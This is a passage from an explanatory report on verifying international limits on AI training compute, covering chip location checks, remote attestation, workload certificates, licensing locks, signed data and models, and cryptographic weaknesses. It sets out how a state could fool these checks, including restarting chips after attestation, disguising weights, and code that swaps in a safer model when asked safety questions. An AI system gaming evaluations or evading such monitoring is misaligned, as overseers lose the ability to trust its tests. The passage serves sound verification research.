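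If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. Its first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and requiring them could take another two years. By December 2030, most chips sold in 2026 would have reached the end of their three-year working life. The Act also exempts chips in the United States and covers only those exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would therefore give an American verifier information about chips in other countries, but give those countries no information about chips in the United States. An agreement between A and B would have to cover the chips on both sides.

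### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a House Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

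Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so this account alone would be weak evidence. Nvidia's conduct is stronger evidence. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require some customers to use a location tool already running on more than 100,000 chips. This makes it hard to argue that chipmakers cannot estimate where cooperative customers keep their chips. A better objection is that neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's announcement shows that the method withstands a customer who steals keys or falsifies data, as smugglers would be likely to do.

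The bill allows for some of this doubt. Commerce must study feasibility and cost before it writes the rule, and may require only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. It can also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. Since audits and attestations count as mechanisms, the Act could take effect even if location pings proved unreliable. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects it to make smuggling more difficult (*H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Imperfect checks could achieve this modest aim, because a check that only a state can defeat would still stop the many smugglers who lack a state's laboratories.

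### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

Nvidia has also objected that built-in controls would weaken the security of its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against backdoors and against kill switches, which let an outsider turn off a chip remotely. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Critics feared that anyone else who obtained the stored keys could also listen.

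In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a different kind of flaw. A Clipper chip sent a block of data with each call to identify the key that investigators would need. The receiving chip checked this block with a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try false blocks until one passed, keeping the strong encryption but shutting the government out. The government later abandoned the scheme. For verification, this flaw is at least as serious a warning as the danger from outsiders, because the device's owner could defeat the control while appearing to comply.

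Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, already contained a clause to this effect, and Huizenga's amendment keeps it. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware.

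The clause rebuts the claim that the Act mandates a kill switch, but it does not forbid one. Even if the Act does not "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, Commerce may still be free to do so under other powers. Concern about a kill switch also had some basis in the original bill, which ordered a study of ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate.

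A location check by itself requires much less than Clipper did. The chip signs a random number, and nobody else needs a copy of its key or the power to switch it off. There is still some risk, because the software that answers the challenge can have faults and whoever controls its updates might add other functions. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, lets outsiders look for such functions, provided they can confirm that the published code is what runs. Excluding physical changes to hardware lowers cost and the risk of a hidden circuit, but it limits the check to the key protection the chip already has.

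### What a known location leaves open

A chip can stay in its approved location and still be put to a prohibited use. For example, a company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling it out. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned customers. To enforce the first requirement, officials need to know who is using the chips and how much computing they use, which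 a ping does not show.

The agreement between A and B has the same gap. B could use 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run of about twelve days while each chip answered every challenge on time from the declared building.

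## Chips that report what they run

To detect that run, A needs to know what software the chips are running as well as where they are. Remote attestation provides some of this information. The chip sends a remote verifier a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, and the verifier checks the statement. The location checks above require a chip to sign a random number. For attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of its software along with the number.

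### How a chip attests to its software

A computer starts in stages. A small program loads a larger one, which loads the system software (the firmware and operating system that control the hardware), and the system software starts the user's job. Anyone who controls an early stage can falsify everything that follows, so the first stage must be something the owner cannot change. This is the root of trust, a secret key and a short program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip.

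Chips build on the root of trust in two ways, often together. With secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature on the next one and halts if an approved party, usually the chip's maker, has not signed it. With measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next before starting it and adds this hash to a running fingerprint:

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>)

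Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash of stage *i*, *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the fingerprint up to that point, and *H* is the formula that computes a new hash from both. Software can add to the fingerprint but cannot reset it without restarting the chip. If B alters the operating system, the stage before it records the altered system's hash before that system runs, and B has no practical way to find later entries that would restore the approved fingerprint.

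A can then query the chip in five steps:

1. A's server sends a new random number.
2. The chip signs this number and the fingerprint with its secret key and returns both as a report.
3. A checks that the report contains the new number, so that B cannot reuse an old report.
4. A checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key back to the maker.
5. A compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values.

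A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular device or company. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the certificate chain for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU returns two public keys, one for its reports and one for its identity, which form a chain with certificates from Nvidia. If the chain is valid, the verifier has evidence that Nvidia made the chip and that the chip is running in its protected mode.

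Even a report that passes every check shows only that the machine started with the approved software, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. B could start a chip correctly, send the report and then restart the chip with different software. Baker and colleagues suggest defences such as an update that permanently enables secure boot, or a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved software. A could also send queries at random times and require an answer sooner than B could restart the chip. At one query per chip per day, B's 100,000 chips would have to answer 1.2 million queries during the twelve-day run.

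A genuine report may also come from a different machine than the one doing the work. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a user check a legitimate server and then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Private Processing, a system that Meta runs for WhatsApp. A verifier can limit the problem by requiring every registered chip to respond using its own key, so that one compliant chip cannot respond for another.

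### Computing on data the owner cannot read

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or being sent. A processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware keep a job's memory encrypted with keys that the machine's owner and its ordinary system software do not have. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Its usual users are companies that rent cloud computers and do not want the provider to see their data. They first ask for an attestation report, and send the key to their data only if the report passes their checks.

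Nvidia built such an environment into the H100. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), it was still suitable only for checks on a single GPU, because it did not cover jobs that use several. Newer chips have partly overcome this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that also encrypts data moving between GPUs and between the GPU and the main Intel processor. The verifier receives one report about the software on the Intel processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both pass. The model's weights, the users' questions and the answers stay protected throughout.

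That covers the GPUs inside one system. A training run on 100,000 chips also sends data across the network between thousands of systems. All that traffic would need protection too, and A would have to check reports from every system.

Confidential computing could let one party to an agreement, A, test the model of another party, B, without seeing the weights. Both parties first examine a test program. B then encrypts the weights and A encrypts the test questions, so that only this program, on specified hardware, can decrypt them. The program runs the test and signs the result. This prevents A from copying the model and B from reading the questions and training the model to pass them. To stop A from extracting the weights through the test itself, B can insist that the results contain very little information. One terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits, whereas 1,000 pass-or-fail results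 give A at most 1,000 bits.

A small version of this already exists. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Claude's developer, Anthropic, and the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined. The pilot shows that a developer and a government can agree on such an arrangement, but it is much weaker evidence about B because Anthropic took part voluntarily. Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have also built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, so the technique does not depend on a single maker.

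### Certificates for each job

An attestation report on the system software can be the same whether a chip is training a model or answering users. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that this software also record each job in what they call a workload certificate. A certificate could contain the chip's signature and fingerprints of the code, the data, the starting weights and the final weights. A receives the certificate, and B keeps the files. If A chooses to examine the job, B has to supply the matching files in a place where A can test them but not take them away.

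When B's engineers load a job, they declare whether it is training or inference, and which parts of the chips' memory will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The system software then checks the declaration against what the chips do, or signs a log so that A can check it later. Training is recognisable because the chips regularly combine the changes to the weights that each has computed, and the main result of the run is the final weights. If B declared the twelve-day run as inference but the weights kept changing, the log would not match the declaration.

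B would therefore try to hide the weights. Its engineers could label them as user data, or encode the finished model in output that looks like ordinary answers. The log therefore has to cover activity inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves the data centre. Nobody yet has a reliable way to recognise weights and data that a skilled programmer has disguised, and Baker and colleagues list this among the main research problems for on-chip verification.

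Certificates could also expose a training run that B splits into pieces that each stay under the limit. B might train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, declare it finished, and use it as the starting point for a "new" model with another 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for a total of nearly twice the limit. If the second run starts with exactly the weights the first produced, the fingerprints match and A can add the two amounts. But if B changed one weight slightly between the runs, the fingerprints would not match, so A would have to require every training run to begin with either verifiably random weights or the unaltered result of a certified job.

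B could also withhold a certificate. One remedy is a counter in the chip's protected memory. If the chip reports that it has issued 4,012 certificates and B hands over 4,011, one is missing. The counter would reveal a missing certificate for even one hour, as long as the approved software was running during that hour. Another remedy is to account for compute using the chip-hours recorded with each certificate. This is less sensitive, because B could spread the forbidden run over its whole fleet and explain the missing 16 hours as maintenance.

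Chips that issue certificates may share a cluster with chips that do not. The unmonitored chips could exchange data without logging it, or an altered main processor could send the AI chips unrecorded instructions. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip obtain proof from its neighbours that they run the required software, and that the main processor list every chip that took part.

Developers had published a limited open-source version of workload certificates by 2023. A company can use it to prove to customers that a model came from particular code and data. The complete system, which would prevent an operator from omitting or disguising a job, is still a proposal.

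### From a genuine report to a kept rule

Suppose the system is complete, and every certificate A receives from B has a valid signature. A might reason that the reports are genuine, so B has kept the rule. But that conclusion also needs four premises:

1. Only the chip can sign with its key.
2. The maker has certified only real chips and approved only honest software.
3. The approved software works as A expects, even when B attacks it.
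4. The code and data show what the computation was for.

The key a chip uses to sign its reports may not be safe, because physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware have succeeded. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that guards keys, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Not all of these expose a key, and makers can often repair a flaw once they know of it, but such flaws are common even in products from experienced companies.

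An attack does more damage to the agreement if B can carry it out on many chips at once. If B has to open each chip to steal its key, seals and sensors make every theft risky. With a flaw it can exploit through software, B could attack every chip at once without breaking a seal. This is more dangerous for A, because inspectors would find nothing wrong with the hardware.

**The maker is honest.** The chain of certificates ends with the maker, so A relies on the maker's word about which keys belong to real chips. A dishonest maker could deceive A even if the mathematics is sound. If B is China and uses Huawei's chips, the government could order Huawei to certify keys that B's engineers hold on ordinary computers. Those computers could then report running any software or job. The maker normally also approves updates, so it could sign one that omits certain jobs from the log.

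If B uses Nvidia's chips, B has to worry instead that an American company will help A spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the maker's key and giving a verifier the power to approve software. The two sides could also produce the approved fingerprints together, by simulating a correct start-up in a protected environment that neither controls alone. These steps make the maker's signature less important, but they do not rule out a copied key or a factory backdoor, so someone both sides trust would also have to watch how the keys are made.

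**The approved software is sound.** A fingerprint identifies the program the chip loaded, but doesn't show whether that program has flaws. B could start the approved system, pass the check and then exploit a programming error to take control without changing the fingerprint. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in recent years. A also has to remove a version from the approved list as soon as someone finds a serious flaw in it. Otherwise, B can keep using that version and still produce a valid report.

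This premise may be the easiest to improve. The system does not need most of what Linux offers, such as windows on a screen or support for thousands of accessories. Some hypervisors, programs that keep jobs on the same machine separate, have only tens of thousands of lines of code. Programmers can also prove mathematically that a small program follows its specification, as they did in 2009 for the operating system seL4. Such a proof assumes that the hardware works as described.

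A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. A Python interpreter, for example, runs whatever instructions it receives, so its fingerprint is the same for a weather forecast and a forbidden training run. A therefore has to analyse the instructions and data themselves, which B can write to mislead. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that does no training and instead copies finished weights that B has hidden in the data. B could use this to give a secretly trained model a false history. They also describe a program that switches to a safer model whenever it receives a question about safety.

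One defence is to restrict the form of the code. In ordinary training, the computer measures the model's error on a batch of data, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Baker and colleagues propose that A accept only code with this structure:

*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*g*<sub>*i*</sub> = ∇<sub>*W*</sub> *L*(*f*(*W*<sub>*i*</sub>, *X*<sub>*i*</sub>))

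Here *W*<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the weights at step *i*, *X*<sub>*i*</sub> for the batch of data, *f* for the model's output and *L* for its error. The gradient *g*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how the error responds to each weight, and *u* is the rule that turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights. A would limit *u* to a short program, perhaps under 10,000 characters, and keep each part from reading files it does not need. B could then no longer overwrite the weights directly and would have to hide the trick inside *f* or *L*, so A could focus on examining those two. But developers would have to fit new training methods into the permitted form or ask for an exception.

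Data need separate checks because B could disguise biological sequences as ordinary text to hide that a model is learning about dangerous organisms. A could compare the statistics of the text with those of normal language, ask B to show where a random sample came from, or have another AI model look for suspicious patterns. Each method can fail, because unusual data may be an honest innovation, and B may have placed a coded message in a public dataset so that it could later cite the dataset as the source.

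Even if A knew all the code and data B ran, A would not know what B did with the results. Suppose B runs a declared model and records 10 billion answers. B could send them to users or use them to train another model at a hidden site. The computation that produces the answers is the same in both cases, so any log on the chip would be the same too. The agreement would have to specify whether producing training data counts towards the limit, and A would need evidence from outside the chip about where the answers went.

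The limit between A and B makes this problem smaller than it would be under a ban on military AI, for example, because A needs to know how much computing went into training each model, but not why B wanted the model. Baker and colleagues argue that certificates could eventually establish the amount of computing more precisely than any measurement from outside the chip. But they expect the security features in current and next-generation AI chips to fail against a determined state. For now, attestation is good evidence about a customer with ordinary means and no influence over the chip's maker. It is weaker evidence about B, which has a state's laboratories and may control a chipmaker.

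### From reporting to permission

Attestation only gives A information, but a chip can also be designed to stop working unless it has permission, which makes it a means of enforcement. In 2024, researchers at the American think tank RAND described two such controls for AI chips: offline licensing and a limit on how many chips can work together.

An offline licence is a small signed file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops or slows down when the allowance is used up. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the operator can deliver the file on a storage device. It must be able to verify its own firmware, reject older versions that lack the licence check, and keep a record of which licences it has already used. The H100 appears to have all three abilities, so engineers might be able to add a minimal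 version of the licence check to existing chips through a software update within about a year. The update alone would not protect the check from physical attacks on the chip.

Licences could help A with hidden data centres, where workload certificates are useless because B would never hand them over. A could issue the next licence only after B had submitted the certificates for the last one. Chips that B had moved to a secret site would then stop when their licences ran out. With fresh 30-day licences, 10,000 diverted chips could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a quarter of the agreed limit, but about 39,000 chips could complete the forbidden run before their licences expired. With seven-day licences, B would need about 165,000 chips. The shorter period is safer for A, but any delay in issuing licences could then stop B's legitimate work within a week.

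O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting cluster size by encrypting the fast links between chips, so that a chip can exchange data only with an approved group. With at most 1,000 chips in a group, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 1,157 days, longer than the chips' working life of about three years. Answering users and training small models could continue as before. But a permitted run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 1,042 days, so the limit would hinder large legal runs almost as much as illegal ones. B could also connect several groups over an ordinary network and have them exchange updates less often, though training would be less efficient. The limit therefore suits a country that should do no large-scale training better than it suits B, which may train up to an agreed amount.

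American lawmakers have considered moving in this direction. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a second stage in the original Chip Security Act that could have led to mandatory anti-tamper features or "functionality throttling", which slows a chip down. Foster's planned licensing bill would go further. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to introduce it in 2027 and wants the licence checked before a chip can connect. A chip that fails to respond gives officials a reason to investigate under the Chip Security Act, whereas a licensing law would keep the chip from working and require its owner to ask for permission.

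This is also why B might refuse. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that China's government summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over a US proposal for tracking functions in exported chips. A lock to which only A held the key would be a much greater concern, since A could use it in an unrelated dispute to shut down B's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Nvidia's objection that a kill switch would be a "gift" to hackers also applies. An attacker could run any chip without permission by stealing the licensing key, or stop all the chips by blocking the delivery of licences.

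Baker and colleagues offer two ways to reduce A's power. The first is to require several parties to approve any refusal of a licence. The second is to have a known group of B's own chips issue the licences while A monitors all communication with them, with spare chips kept in secure storage in case someone sabotages the first group. B would then not need A's consent. If B licensed 100,000 undeclared chips, A would learn of it at once but would have no technical means of stopping the run. A would have about twelve days to persuade B to end it.

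## Signatures on data and models

B's developers can also sign their data and models with ordinary software, without any special chip. A then has a record that B cannot change without A noticing, although B still decides what to sign.

A signature shows that the key's holder approved exactly this file, not that its contents are true, lawful or safe. B could sign pirated books, a false account of where it got them, or a model that failed its safety tests, and every signature would be valid. A signature on one file also does not show that no other files exist.

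### Committing to training data

Suppose the agreement also bans training on data about dangerous pathogens. B has a billion training documents and does not want A to read them. A single hash of the whole collection would bind B to it, but A could check that hash only by obtaining every document. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets B reveal one document at a time:

1. B chooses a secret random number for each document and hashes the two together.
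2. B joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. B repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains.
4. B signs the root and sends it to A.

With four documents, the root is

*R* = *H*(*H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>)), where *h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a document and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> its random number. To reveal document 3, B gives A the document, its random number, *h*<sub>4</sub>, and the joint hash of documents 1 and 2. A recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash, so for a billion documents B supplies 30 hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte. B has no practical way to find a different document that gives the same root, and A learns nothing about the contents of the other documents.

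The random numbers are necessary because a hash does not hide content that someone can guess. Late in 2026, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson published the hash of an unreleased paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone else then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash, according to a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). Without the random numbers, A could use the same method to test whether B had trained on a particular book.

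A can ask B for a random sample of documents. By the sampling rule above, reading 300 gives A a 95% chance of finding forbidden material that makes up 1% of the collection. A thousand papers on pathogens would make up only a millionth of it, and A would have to read about 3 million documents for the same chance of finding one. A program that searches the whole collection in a protected environment would work better, and A could use the root to check that B had supplied the same collection it signed.

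B must sign the root before training starts, and A must keep every root it receives. Otherwise B could assemble a harmless collection afterwards and sign its root, or sign several roots and later present the most convenient one.

### A fourth data set

Suppose B signs the roots of three harmless data sets, trains on these and on a fourth about pathogens, and signs the finished weights. A finds that the signatures are valid, the documents it samples match the roots, and the weights match their hash. The signatures don't connect the weights to the data, so A would get the same results if B had trained only on the fourth set.

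Baker and colleagues require declarations to be complete as well as correct, and this one omits the fourth set. A needs evidence of what the chips processed, which compute accounting is unlikely to provide. If the fourth set is a tenth as large as the other three together, it adds roughly a tenth to the computing. For a declared run of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the addition is 0.015% of the yearly output of 1.7 million H100s. B could avoid even this discrepancy by skipping an equal amount of the declared data.

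A could learn more from a count of the data as they reach the chips. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, present software that checks data and models as they load into a GPU's memory. One of its methods computes a fingerprint for each piece of data and adds the fingerprints together, so that for data sets with nothing in common

*F*(*D*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>2</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>3</sub>) = *F*(*D*<sub>1</sub>) + *F*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) + *F*(*D*<sub>3</sub>)

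If the chips added up the fingerprints of everything they loaded during one pass through the data, a fourth dataset would change the total. The order of the data doesn't affect the total, which is useful because training software shuffles the data.

However, Gan and Ghodsi designed their software to protect an honest user from files that someone else has altered. They assume the user runs the check faithfully. Here the user is B, who could load the fourth set without running the check. A would therefore need either chips that reliably report what they run, or to repeat part of the training to see whether the declared data produce the signed weights.

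### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

B could also submit one model for safety tests and deploy another. To prevent this, the testers can include the tested model's hash in their signed results, and A can later compare that hash with the hash of the model in use.

Much of the software for this exists. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models of any size and format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool lists the model's files with a hash for each, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, and then signs the list. In June, OpenSSF (2025) published a specification with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia signs the models in its public catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes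 Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the signatures must still be checked manually when a server downloads a model.

Tools for signing data and answers are less advanced. Google (2025) named signing data sets as a future goal. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif writes that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a particular model and its training data.

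These tools protect a user against outsiders who swap a file, but they do not protect A if B's own server computes the hash of the deployed model. B could send the approved hash and run a different model, so an inspector or a protected chip has to compute the hash. This need not take long. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a trillion weights would take four and a half hours. Their GPU version was up to 269 times faster, which would reduce this to about a minute if the gain held for larger models. The GPU version can also hash each layer separately, so an auditor can see which layers a developer changed after the main training.

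Developers often run a quantized version of a model, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. This compression causes more trouble because it changes the model's hash. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly from the original. Missing details included the settings used to build the compression software. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details for four collections, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. They also found a setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

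If B only signs the compressed file, A knows who made it but not whether it came from the tested model. A also cannot rely on the file being statistically close to the expected one, because Liu and Tsai showed that a small, targeted change can pass such a comparison. A should therefore test the compressed file itself, or require B to record every setting so that A can repeat the compression. The publishers in the sample did not have to make their files checkable, so the result of zero out of 198 probably reflects their habits more than a technical barrier.

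### A record of the approved system

Inspectors can also use a hash to record software they have examined. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes this for military systems such as drones. Suppose a treaty requires a human to decide when a drone fires. The inspectors examine only the software that controls the weapon and trace where its commands can come from. The state may keep other parts secret, such as the operating system, but the inspectors assume that AI controls those parts. Once they approve the code, they record its hash. On a later visit they hash the installed code again, and a match shows that it hasn't changed.

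The record is typically 32 bytes long and does not disclose the code. But the inspectors need a trustworthy way to read the installed software, since a modified drone could display the approved hash. Every legitimate update changes the hash, so it requires a new approval. In a data centre, A could reduce this work by recording only a small program that rarely changes, such as the one that logs jobs. As with a chip's fingerprint, a match does not reveal flaws that the inspectors missed when they approved the code.

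### Issuing, storing and revoking keys

Nvidia certifies the permanent identity keys in its GPUs through its own root key (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). According to Nvidia's documentation for the security chip in its network switches, the root key certifies a second key at headquarters, which certifies one for each factory, and the factories certify the devices. For another security component, Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else. A and B could not replace Nvidia's authority with their own without the company's help.

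A thief with a factory's key can certify any number of chips that don't exist. If A revoked the key, it would have to reject every chip certified with that key, including the genuine ones, until someone certified them again. The agreement must therefore specify who may revoke a key. A could use a unilateral right to discredit B's whole fleet during an unrelated dispute, but if both sides must consent, B could block the revocation of a key that its own engineers stole. One compromise would let either side suspend a key for a few days while inspectors examined the chips.

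B's developers hold the keys that sign data and models, so B might disown an awkward signature by claiming that someone stole the key. The agreement could hold B responsible for everything signed before it reported a theft. Another option is Sigstore, a signing system that OpenSSF's tool supports. It issues a short-lived key tied to the signer's online identity and records the signature in a public log. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this approach greatly reduces the burden of managing keys. The log would also make it harder for B to backdate a root. But A would have to trust whoever confirms the identities and runs the log, and B's government could pressure a company in its territory. Each side could keep its own copy of the log to detect later changes.

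### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Storing a secret key carefully does not protect it if someone can calculate it from the public key. Every signature scheme relies on a mathematical problem that makes this calculation impractically slow. If B could solve that problem for its chips' keys, it could forge their reports without opening an enclosure or breaking a seal.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses of this general kind. Researchers at the two companies had separately found them in cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand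 both quantum and ordinary computers. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery that affects current cryptography, according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory telling operators of sensitive systems to list certain algorithms they use, including most elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures. Outside experts have tried to infer from it how secure these curves are. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves, such as the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger keys.

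Later evidence favours Valsorda's reading. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will soon reject P-256 in certificates that vouch for other certificates, but will still accept RSA-2048, an older method. Petersson (2026) reports in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256 is broken. This claim is second-hand, and neither company has confirmed it.

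The secrecy is a problem for an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government. If A is the United States, B may suspect that A can forge signatures B still trusts, and B could dismiss an incriminating chip report as a forgery. A also has to worry that B's laboratories have found the same weaknesses.

Hash trees are probably safer, since the list the NSA asks for covers signatures, certificates and key exchange. A and B can therefore preserve old evidence by hashing all the signed records they both still accept as genuine and signing the hash with a newer method. A later forgery would not match that hash.

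### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Moving data and models to post-quantum signatures is fairly simple. B installs new software, creates a new key and signs the files again. The main replacement is ML-DSA, a NIST standard. At its highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic curve P-384. The difference is negligible next to a terabyte of weights. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

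Installed chips are harder to change because their keys, and sometimes the circuits or programs that use them, are permanent. Garrett writes that most Trusted Platform Modules more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Owners can switch such a module from P-256 to RSA-2048, but it then signs much more slowly.

Even if an update adds ML-DSA to a chip, A must make sure that the new key belongs to the same chip. The chip could sign the new key with its old one, but so could anyone who had calculated the old key. Either someone would have to visit the chips, or A and B would have to finish replacing the keys before anyone could calculate the old ones.

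A partial replacement offers little protection. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once every vulnerable trust anchor, such as an old root key, has been removed. If A updated 99% of the chips but still accepted the old root for the rest, B could break that root and certify chips that don't exist. The high price of such an attack would do little to protect the root. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a security module costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. A $10 million mathematical attack would therefore be a poor way to steal one chip's key, but well worth the money for a key that certifies millions of chips.

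Where ML-DSA is not yet possible, the NSA accepts P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys for roots. It also wants operators to be able to swap algorithms, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The three-year working life of AI chips helps, because most of those installed in 2026 will be out of service by the end of 2029. But their successors will have the same problem unless designers make the signing method replaceable.

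The new post-quantum signature schemes may need replacing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a scheme that NIST was considering and nobody had yet deployed. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

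In November, Anthropic also reported a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematical problem behind ML-DSA. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this attack would need vastly more computing against the current standard than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. CIRG still recommends using the highest practical security level and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

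A and B could follow this advice by requiring two signatures, each from a different scheme, on every important record, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. For model weights and software approvals, which need few signatures, one of the two could be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hashes. Its signatures are roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, too small to matter for files this large.

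## Proving or repeating a computation

B's signatures on its three harmless data sets were valid, but nothing showed that the finished weights came from that data. A can test this by repeating part of the training and checking whether it produces the same weights, which is called re-execution. B can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that shows B did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Both methods also work for inference, where they can check whether an approved model produced a given answer.

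### Repeating part of a training run

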